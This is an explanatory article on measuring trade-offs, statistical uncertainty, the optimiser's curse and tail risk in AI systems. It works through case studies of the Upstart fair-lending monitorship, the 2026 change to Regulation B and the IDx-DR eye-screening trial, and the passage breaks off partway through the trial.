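# Measuring the trade-offs, uncertainty and risk of AI optimisation, and using the measurements to judge trustworthiness

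## What is being measured: objectives, trade-offs, uncertainty and risk

Developers build most modern AI systems by optimisation. They pick a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the share of past loan applications that a model classifies correctly, and repeatedly adjust the system to make that quantity as high as they can. This quantity, the system's *objective*, is rarely exactly what the developers want. A lender wants loans that borrowers will repay, and a chatbot company wants answers that are true and useful, but nobody can score either directly during training. Developers therefore use a measurable *proxy*, such as past repayment records or users' ratings of answers. Under strong *optimisation pressure*, when developers push the objective very hard, a system may score well on the proxy while doing worse on the real aim, or on fairness, privacy or safety.

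An *assessor* is anyone outside the development team who judges an AI system, such as a regulator, an auditor, a certification body or sometimes a court-appointed monitor. Assessors usually receive a high score, which does not by itself show what the developer gave up to reach it, how inaccurate it might be, or how bad the outcomes are in the cases that went wrong. The tools for answering these questions come mostly from economics and statistics, and one small invented example can introduce nearly all of them.

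### Trade-offs

Suppose a lender is choosing between three models that predict whether an applicant will repay. A model's accuracy is the share of applicants it predicts correctly. The gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups of applicants, such as men and women, so a smaller gap is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12 points |
| B | 88% | 6 points |
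| C | 87% | 8 points |

B is more accurate than C and has a smaller gap, so B *dominates* C, and nobody has a reason to pick C if only these two measures matter. Choosing between A and B is harder, since each beats the other on one measure. A and B make up the *trade-off frontier*, which economists call the Pareto frontier. It is the set of achievable systems for which any gain on one measure requires a loss on another. The lender can deploy only one model, and the point it chooses on the frontier is its *operating point*.

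Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 2 points and the gap by 6 points, so the *exchange rate* is 3 points of gap removed for each point of accuracy lost. This rate holds only near A and B. A lender that went further than B might lose 2 or 3 points of accuracy to remove the next point of gap, because the improvements that sacrifice the least accuracy usually come first.

A frontier also depends on how thorough the search for models was. The one in the table covers only the three models the lender tried. If a fourth model exists with 90% accuracy and a 6-point gap, it dominates both A and B, and the conflict between fairness and accuracy appeared only because the search was too short. A developer who claims that improving fairness reduces accuracy should therefore describe the search to the assessor as well as report the accuracy and fairness figures.

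### Error bars

The figures in the table come from a finite number of test cases, and a different set of cases would have given slightly different figures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard statistics for AI tests. The *standard error* measures how far a test score typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases. For a test with right and wrong answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases and a score of 90%, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For model A, the interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

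If the lender tested A and B on separate sets of 1,000 applicants each, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. That is 1.4 points, which gives a margin of about 2.7 points either way. The observed difference is 2 points, so the data are compatible with B being just as accurate as A.

The gap is noisier still, because each group supplies only part of the cases. With 500 applicants from each group, the margin of error on A's 12-point gap is about 3.6 points. If the smaller group supplies only 100 of the 1,000, the margin grows to about 8 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 20. B's dominance over C rests on differences of 1 and 2 points, both well inside the noise. The exchange rate is the least certain. Even if the 6-point improvement in the gap were exact, moving from A to B could lose as much as 4.7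 points of accuracy, which would make the rate very poor, or it could lose none.

Much of this noise is avoidable. When each model is tested on a separate set of applicants, one set may be easier by chance. In a *paired test*, both models are tested on the same cases and the analyst compares their results case by case, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. Only the cases where the models disagree help show which is better. Suppose that, of the 1,000 applicants, only A is right on 40 and only B is right on 20. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error falls to about 0.8 points and its margin of error to 1.5, so the lender can now conclude that A is more accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the lender would need roughly 1,200 shared cases, compared with about 3,800 per model on separate sets.

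Pairing helps more when the models tend to do badly on the same cases. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference (his worked example gives a reduction of a third, which is an arithmetic error). If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing has no benefit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies pairing to six small open language models that answered the same 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant differences stayed at five out of fifteen. Pairing requires no extra testing when the models already share a test set, but an assessor shouldn't expect it to settle every close comparison.

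Error bars can also be too narrow, because the formula above assumes that the cases are independent, and often they aren't. A reading test has several questions on each passage, and a lender's file may hold many applicants from one employer. When Miller allowed for such clusters in DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that typical pipelines for testing language models produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

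### What more test data can and cannot settle

All the error bars so far describe *sampling uncertainty*, which comes from testing on a finite sample. More test cases reduce it, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

The assessor has to know what the sample is supposed to represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two measures in *New Report* (February 2026), which announces its guidance on AI test statistics. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed list of questions, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy need wider error bars because the listed questions are themselves a sample. The difference between two language models may therefore be statistically significant for the list but not for the wider set. An assessor who wants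 to know how a system will treat future applicants needs the generalised figure.

In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) trace *model uncertainty* to doubt about the training data, including its labels, and about which model is the right one. Suppose the lender trains model A ten times with different random starting points. All ten versions might score 90% and still disagree about a particular applicant, whose loan would then depend on which starting point was used. More or better training data might remove that disagreement, but a larger test set would only measure it more precisely.

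Adel and colleagues recommend that a system report probabilities instead of verdicts alone, and that testers check those probabilities by *calibration analysis*. The tester groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares each group's probability with how often the predicted outcome occurred. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of default will default. The check needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on, and its results apply only to people who resemble those cases.

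That limit leads to *shift uncertainty*, the doubt about whether a test result will hold once users, conditions or behaviour change. Suppose the lender tests model A on a million past applicants, which shrinks the standard error to 0.03 points. The lender then opens a branch in another region. A tenth of its applicants now come from there, and the model is right about only half of them. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 86%, a fall of more than a hundred times the standard error. The original test could not have revealed this, however many cases it had. Adel and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model trained on brain scans from one part of the world may need adjusting before doctors use it in another.

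Mathematical proof doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) argues that a proof that a machine-learned model is, for example, fair or robust must state its assumptions about the data, including data nobody has seen yet. Those may well be the same assumptions that went into building the model, which would make the argument circular unless someone checks them in another way. So shift uncertainty requires a different kind of evidence, from tests in new places and monitoring after release.

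### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value makes overestimation more likely, even when the estimate for each option is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) is short. Let W be the top-scoring option and T the truly best one. W's estimate is at least as high as T's because W came top, and W's true value is no higher than T's because T is the best. So W's overshoot, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as T's overshoot, which averages zero. W's average overshoot therefore cannot be negative, and with noisy estimates of similar options it is positive.

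The overestimate grows with the number of options. If the options are all equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner looks better than it is by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with 100. If the lender trains 100 variants of model A, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on its own 1,000 cases, the best will score around 92.4%. That apparent gain is due entirely to chance, and it is bigger than the difference between A and B.

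The effect is smaller when the candidates share the same errors, as when they face the same test cases, because a shared error does not raise one candidate above the others. It is also smaller when the candidates really differ, although the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options spaced one standard error apart, their original paper put the average disappointment at 0.22 standard errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found a mistake in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54.

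They also proposed correcting for this by pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the candidates' true accuracies vary about as much as the noise does, the lender should expect roughly half of the winner's measured lead over the average to be real. The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is that someone has to supply the prior expectations. A fresh test of the winner does not require them.

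Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured both the curse and the fresh-test remedy. They had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept each rewrite that scored better on a small test set, reused in every round. They then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The reported score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but sampling error still left single estimates off by about 6 points.

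An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried, and on which data. The number of comparisons matters in league tables too. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the usual 5% significance level. In 19% of the runs, at least one difference was statistically significant. Among the six actual models, only three of the five significant differences remained so after correction for the number of comparisons. One way to stop developers from tuning to a test is to keep it from them. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that scores models on datasets their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

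Hidden test data won't help where the error comes from distribution shift. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a model that predicts outcomes well on most historical data but badly in one rare region. Its average error is tiny because so few cases fall there. An optimiser looking for the decision with the best predicted outcome can still end up in that region, because the model overestimates outcomes there. One response, in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), is to work out the trade-off frontier between a new policy's expected value and the strength of the statistical evidence that it beats the old one. A cautious lender, for example, may prefer a smaller gain that it can demonstrate.

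### Average loss and the worst cases

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the assessor has to assign a loss to each case, in money, injuries or some other unit. If 95 of 100 cases cause no loss, four cause a loss of 10 each and one causes a loss of 100, the average loss is 140 divided by 100, or 1.4.

That average would be the same if each of the 100 cases lost 1.4, but the effect on the people concerned would be very different. *Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, distinguishes the two situations. It is the mean loss in the worst share of cases, with the share fixed in advance. Here the worst 5% are the four losses of 10 and the single loss of 100, so their mean is 28. If every case lost 1.4, it would be 1.4. The loss at the 95% mark would miss all five losses, because the 95th case, counting up from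 the mildest, loses nothing.

The choice of 5% is a judgement. At 1% the figure would be 100, and at 100% it would be the average. A *tail risk* measure like this is also much harder to estimate than an average, because it depends on very few observations. If one case in 100 really does carry a loss of 100, then 37% of random samples of 100 cases will contain none of them. An assessor whose sample lacked such a case but otherwise matched this one would compute an average loss of 0.4 and a worst-5% mean of 8, and nothing in the data would indicate that a larger loss was possible.

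### Lists of trustworthy properties

Official bodies have tried to say what all these measurements should be about. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
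- fair, with harmful bias managed

The European Commission's expert group on AI published seven requirements in 2019, which later fed into the legal duties of the EU AI Act. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) lists them as human control over the system, technical soundness and safety, privacy and careful data handling, openness about how the system works, fair treatment of different groups, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for the results.

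The two lists largely overlap. The European one adds human oversight and the effects on society and the environment, while NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. Both lists are open to dispute and revision. NIST is rewriting its framework after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* page.

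An assessor can use a list of this sort to decide what to examine, but reaching a verdict also requires a way to measure each property, a threshold for it, and a rule for what happens when properties conflict. Even measurement is contentious. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, counted more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, and Wing notes that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that US law sets a maximum electricity use for refrigerators, in kilowatt-hours a year, but they found no comparable thresholds in AI regulation. New York City's law on automated hiring required an independent bias audit but set no pass mark. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and says that analysing a trade-off can show that it exists and how large it is, but not how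 to resolve it.

Thresholds are not enough to choose a model either. Suppose an assessor requires the lender's model to be at least 85% accurate with a gap of at most 10 points. A fails, but B and C both pass, so the lender may deploy C even though B dominates it. If the assessor raises the accuracy requirement to 89%, no model passes on the measured figures. But with 1,000 test cases, B's confidence interval runs from 86% to 90%, so its true accuracy may still meet the stricter requirement.

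## Upstart's credit model: when is a fairer model accurate enough?

Upstart is a US company that uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate, on behalf of the banks and investors that supply the money. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders who used such data were charging graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this, but on 1 December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an independent Monitor test the model and publish the findings.

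The law firm Relman Colfax acted as the Monitor, together with the machine-learning company Sentrana and the statistical consultancy BLDS. It published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The second (Relman Colfax, 2021) describes the method, the third (Relman Colfax, 2022) applies it to Upstart's model, and the last (Relman Colfax, 2024) explains why Upstart and the Monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose.

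Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that, on average, colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group matched other colleges. The Monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't show whether these changes helped.

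### Measuring the gap in approvals

Upstart gave the Monitor borrower data, a list of the variables available to the model, and labels for each person's race, sex and age group. Lenders outside the mortgage market don't usually know an applicant's race, so Upstart estimated it from surname and location. Someone with a 50% estimated chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. These race estimates add error that testing more applicants would not remove. The Monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

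The Monitor also excluded anyone who failed the minimum requirements of every partner bank, so that any gap it found would come from Upstart's model and not from the banks' rules.

Its test follows a doctrine in US discrimination law called *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The test has three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
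2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could a different model serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

For the first step, the Monitor used the *adverse impact ratio*, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If Upstart approved 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.84. The Monitor continued to the later steps only if a ratio was below 0.90 and chance was unlikely to explain the gap.

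US employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb of 0.80, so a ratio of 0.84 would pass under their rule and fail under the Monitor's threshold of 0.90. The Monitor chose the stricter figure partly because a developer can rebuild and retest an automated credit model much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring procedure. Using a threshold also makes more alternative models acceptable. In the Monitor's invented example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any loss for any group would exclude that model, but the 0.90 rule allows it because the ratio for women stays far above the threshold.

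The comparison uses raw approval rates, not adjusted for credit scores or income. Adjusting for those criteria would assume they are necessary, but the third step is meant to test whether other criteria would work as well and do less harm.

The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The ratios for women, and for Hispanic applicants in the later data, were between 0.90 and 1. The Monitor measured gaps in interest rates separately, and these stayed within its limits for every group. According to Relman Colfax, many credit models produce a ratio below the threshold for at least one group, and such a ratio does not prove a violation. But under the Monitor's method, the lender must then look for a less discriminatory model.

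### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Upstart's core model predicts how likely each borrower is to default or to repay early, which deprives the lender of interest. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart turns the applicant down if the rate is above the maximum that every eligible lender allows. The Monitor assumed that accurate prediction is a legitimate business need and searched for alternatives to the core model, working at first on a replica of it. The search went as follows:

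1. Choose a subset of the existing variables. An optimisation program explored many combinations, because variables that look harmless one at a time can widen the gap together.
2. Tune the *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer fixes before training. The settings that suit the full set of variables may not suit a smaller one.
3. Retrain the model and measure both its accuracy and its effect on each group.
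4. Retrain the most promising candidates in Upstart's own systems, and run the pricing and approval stages to see who would actually get a loan.

The Monitor used the race labels to compare candidates, but no candidate took race as an input.

A candidate also could not be meaningfully less accurate than the existing model, which the Monitor called the *baseline*, and it had to pass the usual checks on a new credit model. It could not push another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsen a ratio already below 0.90, or predict risk much less accurately for another group. The improvement for the disadvantaged group had to be statistically significant but could be of any size.

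This kind of search can't correct for the fact that Upstart has repayment data only on applicants it approved who then took the loan. If earlier versions of the model wrongly rejected people who would have repaid, the data won't show the mistake, and both the baseline and the alternatives will tend to repeat it.

### Two alternatives

The Monitor discarded most candidates because they lost too much accuracy or did not improve the ratios. It reported in detail on two, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential Error Metric, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment, so a lower value is better.

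| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to 0.90 or more |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models would approve more Black applicants and lower their average interest rate. Only Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, which implies that Model 2 left Black applicants below that threshold. Model 2 had the largest gain among the many candidates that met the accuracy condition, so its measured gain may be somewhat too high (the optimiser's curse).

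Upstart earns a fee on each loan that an applicant accepts, so either alternative would raise its direct income, while its partners would expect to lose profit. Each extra point of accepted loans lowers expected profit by about 1 point in the move from the baseline to Model 2, and by about 1.3 points in the move from Model 2 to Model 4. The accuracy lost for each point gained in the approval ratio is more important, but outsiders cannot calculate it because the public report leaves out the ratios.

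The profit figures probably overstate the cost. The Monitor had to calculate them as if the baseline's predictions were true, so an applicant counted as underpriced whenever an alternative model rated them safer than the baseline did. But the Monitor found that all three models overpredicted default, and that Model 4 did so the least.

The Monitor also examined how well each model identified borrowers who defaulted, since lending to people who cannot repay would harm them. Model 2 did as well as the baseline. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay (one sentence in the report mistakenly states the opposite about the missed defaults).

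Upstart updated its model before the Monitor had finished, so the Monitor never formally recommended Model 2, although it said it probably would have. It had not yet checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for other groups, which was one of its conditions. The Monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later models, and the two sides disagreed about this.

### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

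Upstart estimates accuracy by *cross-validation*. It divides its borrower data at random into equal parts, called folds. With five folds, it trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested on each fold once. The Error Metric varies from fold to fold. From five folds, the Monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the baseline's average Error Metric. On the usual assumptions, the average on similar data would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95% chance of falling within 20.

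The Monitor proposed to accept any alternative whose average was no more than 10 points worse than the baseline's. It reasoned that Upstart had deployed the baseline knowing it might perform anywhere in that range, so performance in the range must meet Upstart's business needs. US courts have accepted similar reasoning in employment cases, where employers may treat test scores within a band as equal because small differences reflect measurement error.

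The Monitor preferred the 10-point band to the 20-point one because an alternative's performance is uncertain too. If an alternative's average also has a standard error of 10 points, a model exactly as accurate as the baseline would fall inside the 10-point band 68% of the time, compared with 63% for Model 2 and 29% for Model 4.

Upstart instead compares models with a paired test. It trains and tests both models on the same folds, collects at least 15 differences between their results, and tests whether the average difference is above zero. Invented figures for five folds show how much the two methods' results can differ.

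| Fold | Baseline's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 972 | 976 | 4 |
| 2 | 986 | 992 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,014 | 1,018 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 1,034 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of 9.9 points, so the alternative falls well inside the Monitor's band. But the alternative is worse on every fold, by nearly the same amount each time. The average difference has a standard error of only 0.45 points, so there is little doubt that the alternative is less accurate on data like these.

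The second figure is much smaller because pairing cancels the differences in difficulty between folds. Upstart argued that the Monitor's method was statistically unsound because it measured the uncertainty of the baseline alone, not of the difference between the models. Upstart has the better argument on this point. A commuter whose journey takes 30 to 50 minutes, depending on traffic, would still object to a route that added five minutes every day. Similarly, Upstart can accept that its baseline will have bad years and still object to a model that does worse than the baseline every year.

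The Monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. With enough data, a paired test would detect a loss of half a point. Upstart optimises its baseline for the Error Metric, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse on that metric. If a lender may reject an alternative for any measurable loss, it will rarely adopt one. The Monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Some lenders already tolerate larger losses. They may accept a fall of up to 5% in a standard accuracy measure between development data and later data, and apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. Upstart answered that, unlike a bank, it depends on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

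To find out whether small losses in accuracy matter in practice, the Monitor tested two models on later loans. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of data from before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's Error Metric was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse. The Monitor also split the 2019 loans into five parts, and the alternative did better than the baseline on two of them.

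If that result is typical, a paired test on past data gives a precise answer about a difference that largely disappears in use, which is a case of shift uncertainty. But the experiment is weak evidence. The Monitor lists three limitations:

- It used a simpler model than Upstart's, because it could not retrain the full model on the older data alone.
- It chose which variables to drop by using data up to early 2021, so information from the test periods leaked into the alternative.
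- It could test only on loans that Upstart had approved.

The leak affected both test sets, so it doesn't obviously explain why the difference shrank. The test also covered only one quarter, immediately after the training period. Even if the alternative were worse, with only a 20% chance of winning on any one part, it would still win on at least two of the five about 26% of the time.

A more basic problem with the Monitor's band is that its width depends on how precisely Upstart has measured the baseline. The Monitor's method gives a band of about 10 points with five folds, but about 5 points with 15. Model 2, at 4.8 points, passes either way, but the alternative in the later-loans experiment, at 8.9 points, would pass with five folds and fail with 15, even though the model and its value to a lender are the same. A lender with little data would have to accept large losses of accuracy, while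 one with a lot of data could reject almost everything. The Monitor said that the 5-point band was probably too narrow, because repeated splits of the same data are not independent, and it declined to set a fixed number for the future. The 10-point figure is also rough. Even if the five folds were independent and normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the standard error would run from about 6 to 29 points.

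Requiring an alternative to be as accurate as the baseline doesn't avoid the problem, because no test on a finite sample can show that two models have exactly the same accuracy. If the alternative passes when a paired test finds no significant difference, a small sample makes it easier for a less accurate model to pass. If the alternative must be significantly more accurate, a small sample makes it harder for a more accurate model to pass.

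A better rule would combine the two approaches. The lender and the assessor would first agree on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, then use a paired test to check whether the alternative's loss is smaller. Medical statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 3.8 to 6.2 points. The alternative would pass if the agreed limit were 10 points and fail if it were 3. If the limit were 5, the result would be inconclusive, and more testing would help.

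Someone still has to choose the limit, but they can express it as lost profit, which a business or a court understands. For Models 2 and 4, each point on the Error Metric corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.8% of the partners' expected profit. The Monitor's 10-point band would therefore allow a loss of about 8%, if the pessimistic profit estimates are right. Upstart doesn't usually replace a model for an improvement of less than 1 point, because the gain wouldn't justify the cost of the update. That suggests it could tolerate a loss of 1 point, but not necessarily 10.

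Upstart and the Monitor never reached an agreement. Upstart adopted nearly all of the Monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and the remaining conditions on alternatives. It also developed a search technique in which a second model checks the first for disparities and feeds back corrections. Because of the operating cost, Upstart planned to use this technique to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to use older methods between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the Monitor did not verify this.

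### Why fairer models of similar accuracy exist

The search could find a model like Model 2 because a dataset rarely determines a single best model. Many models can fit the same records almost equally well while using different variables and treating individual applicants differently. Statisticians call these models a *Rashomon set*, after the Japanese film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it as every model f of a given type for which

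obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε,

where f̂ is the best model on the data, obj is the error plus any penalty for complexity, and ε is a small tolerance, typically equivalent to 1 to 3% of accuracy. The Monitor's rule works in much the same way, with a tolerance of 10 Error Metric points, and its search looks among the models that qualify for the one with the smallest approval gap. The dispute with Upstart is in effect about how large ε should be.

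Having many good models can also protect against manipulation. Hsu and colleagues altered inputs so that the best decision tree in a set would misclassify them, then tested the other trees on the same inputs. The trees that disagreed most with the best one on ordinary data tended to make the fewest mistakes. A lender that caught applicants gaming its model could therefore switch to another of similar accuracy without retraining.

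The same variety reduces privacy, however. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records and tried to reconstruct those records from up to 200 of the trees. They recovered more when the trees differed more from one another. For an assessor, the best proof that a developer searched thoroughly would be the full list of candidate models, but publishing them all could reveal more about the borrowers in the training data than publishing one. Confidential inspection, which Upstart allowed, reduces that risk.

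The researchers also proved that a good model stays good after a small enough change in the population, but the guarantee is of limited use in lending. A model within 5 percentage points of the best before the change is guaranteed only to be within 10 points of the new best afterwards. The proof also assumes that the link between an applicant's characteristics and the outcome stays the same, but a recession could easily change it.

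### The law since July 2026

When the monitorship ended, no court had decided how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model. The federal government has since withdrawn the provision that gave the question most of its legal force. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. From 1977, the regulation recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed that test and added a statement that the Act does not recognise it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

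The CFPB argues that the Act prohibits discrimination based on race or other characteristics but, unlike the employment and housing laws, does not mention the effects of a practice. The regulation had based its effects test on committee reports from 1976, when Congress amended the Act. The CFPB also feared that liability for disparate impact would lead lenders to consider race to avoid lawsuits. That concern is directly relevant to the Monitor's search, which used estimates of race to choose between models, although the models did not use those estimates. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many opponents argued that the growth of complex AI systems makes an effects test more necessary.

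Lenders still face other limits. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law-firm blog, points out that the rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, and that using a stand-in for race can still count as intentional discrimination. The Monitor had tested for such stand-ins and found no quantitative evidence of them in Upstart's individual variables, though it could not rule out that the model created them by combining variables. Because the Fair Housing Act covers only loans connected with housing, whether lenders must still look for a less discriminatory model for most other personal loans depends on state law, unless the courts reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

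The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. One of the plaintiffs is BLDS, the consultancy that gave the Monitor statistical advice. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will end up in the Supreme Court. A victory for the plaintiffs could restore the effects test, but it would not settle how much less accurate an alternative model is allowed to be.

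## An autonomous eye-disease test: fixing the acceptable errors before the trial

Upstart and its Monitor already had candidate models when they argued about how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. The maker of a medical device can settle this kind of question with its regulator before testing begins. IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease in people with diabetes, is a well-documented example. In April 2018, it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

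Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations doctors recommend. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph each eye twice, and the IDx-DR software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others repeat the test later.

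### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

A test like this can miss the disease or flag someone who doesn't have it. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Overall accuracy can be high even when one of these is very low. If 10% of patients have the disease, a test that clears everybody is 90% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

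Many tests compute a score for each patient and flag those who score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more people, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows the sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. It is the trade-off frontier of a single model, and the chosen threshold is the operating point.

IDx-DR reports categories rather than a score, so outsiders cannot plot how its sensitivity trades off against its specificity. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) plotted this trade-off for a rival system, RetCAD, which scores each eye from 0 to 5. They compared three thresholds in 1,618 patients at a German diabetes hospital.

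| RetCAD flags scores above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the maker's setting) | 70.4% | 93.9% |
| 1.02 | 86.9% | 82.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 69.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.02 loses about 0.7 points of specificity for each point of sensitivity gained. Lowering it further, from 1.02 to 0.1, loses 2 points of specificity for each point of sensitivity. The gains may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose the lower thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured the results.

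The threshold of 1.02 maximises the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but a missed case can lead to a patient losing their sight, while a false alarm usually leads to a visit to a specialist. Poschkamp and colleagues recommended a threshold of 0.1 for their hospital, and noted that a poorer health system might reasonably refer only severe cases.

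### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the FDA's decision. The test's maker paid for the study, and the FDA advised on the endpoints and the statistics. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software rejected their images, they could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more.

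The trial also needed a *reference standard*, the result that counts as the truth. Professional photographers took three-dimensional photographs of the same participants, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. This comparison was more demanding than an earlier laboratory study, in which the experts graded the same images as the software and an almost identical version of the system reached 97% sensitivity.

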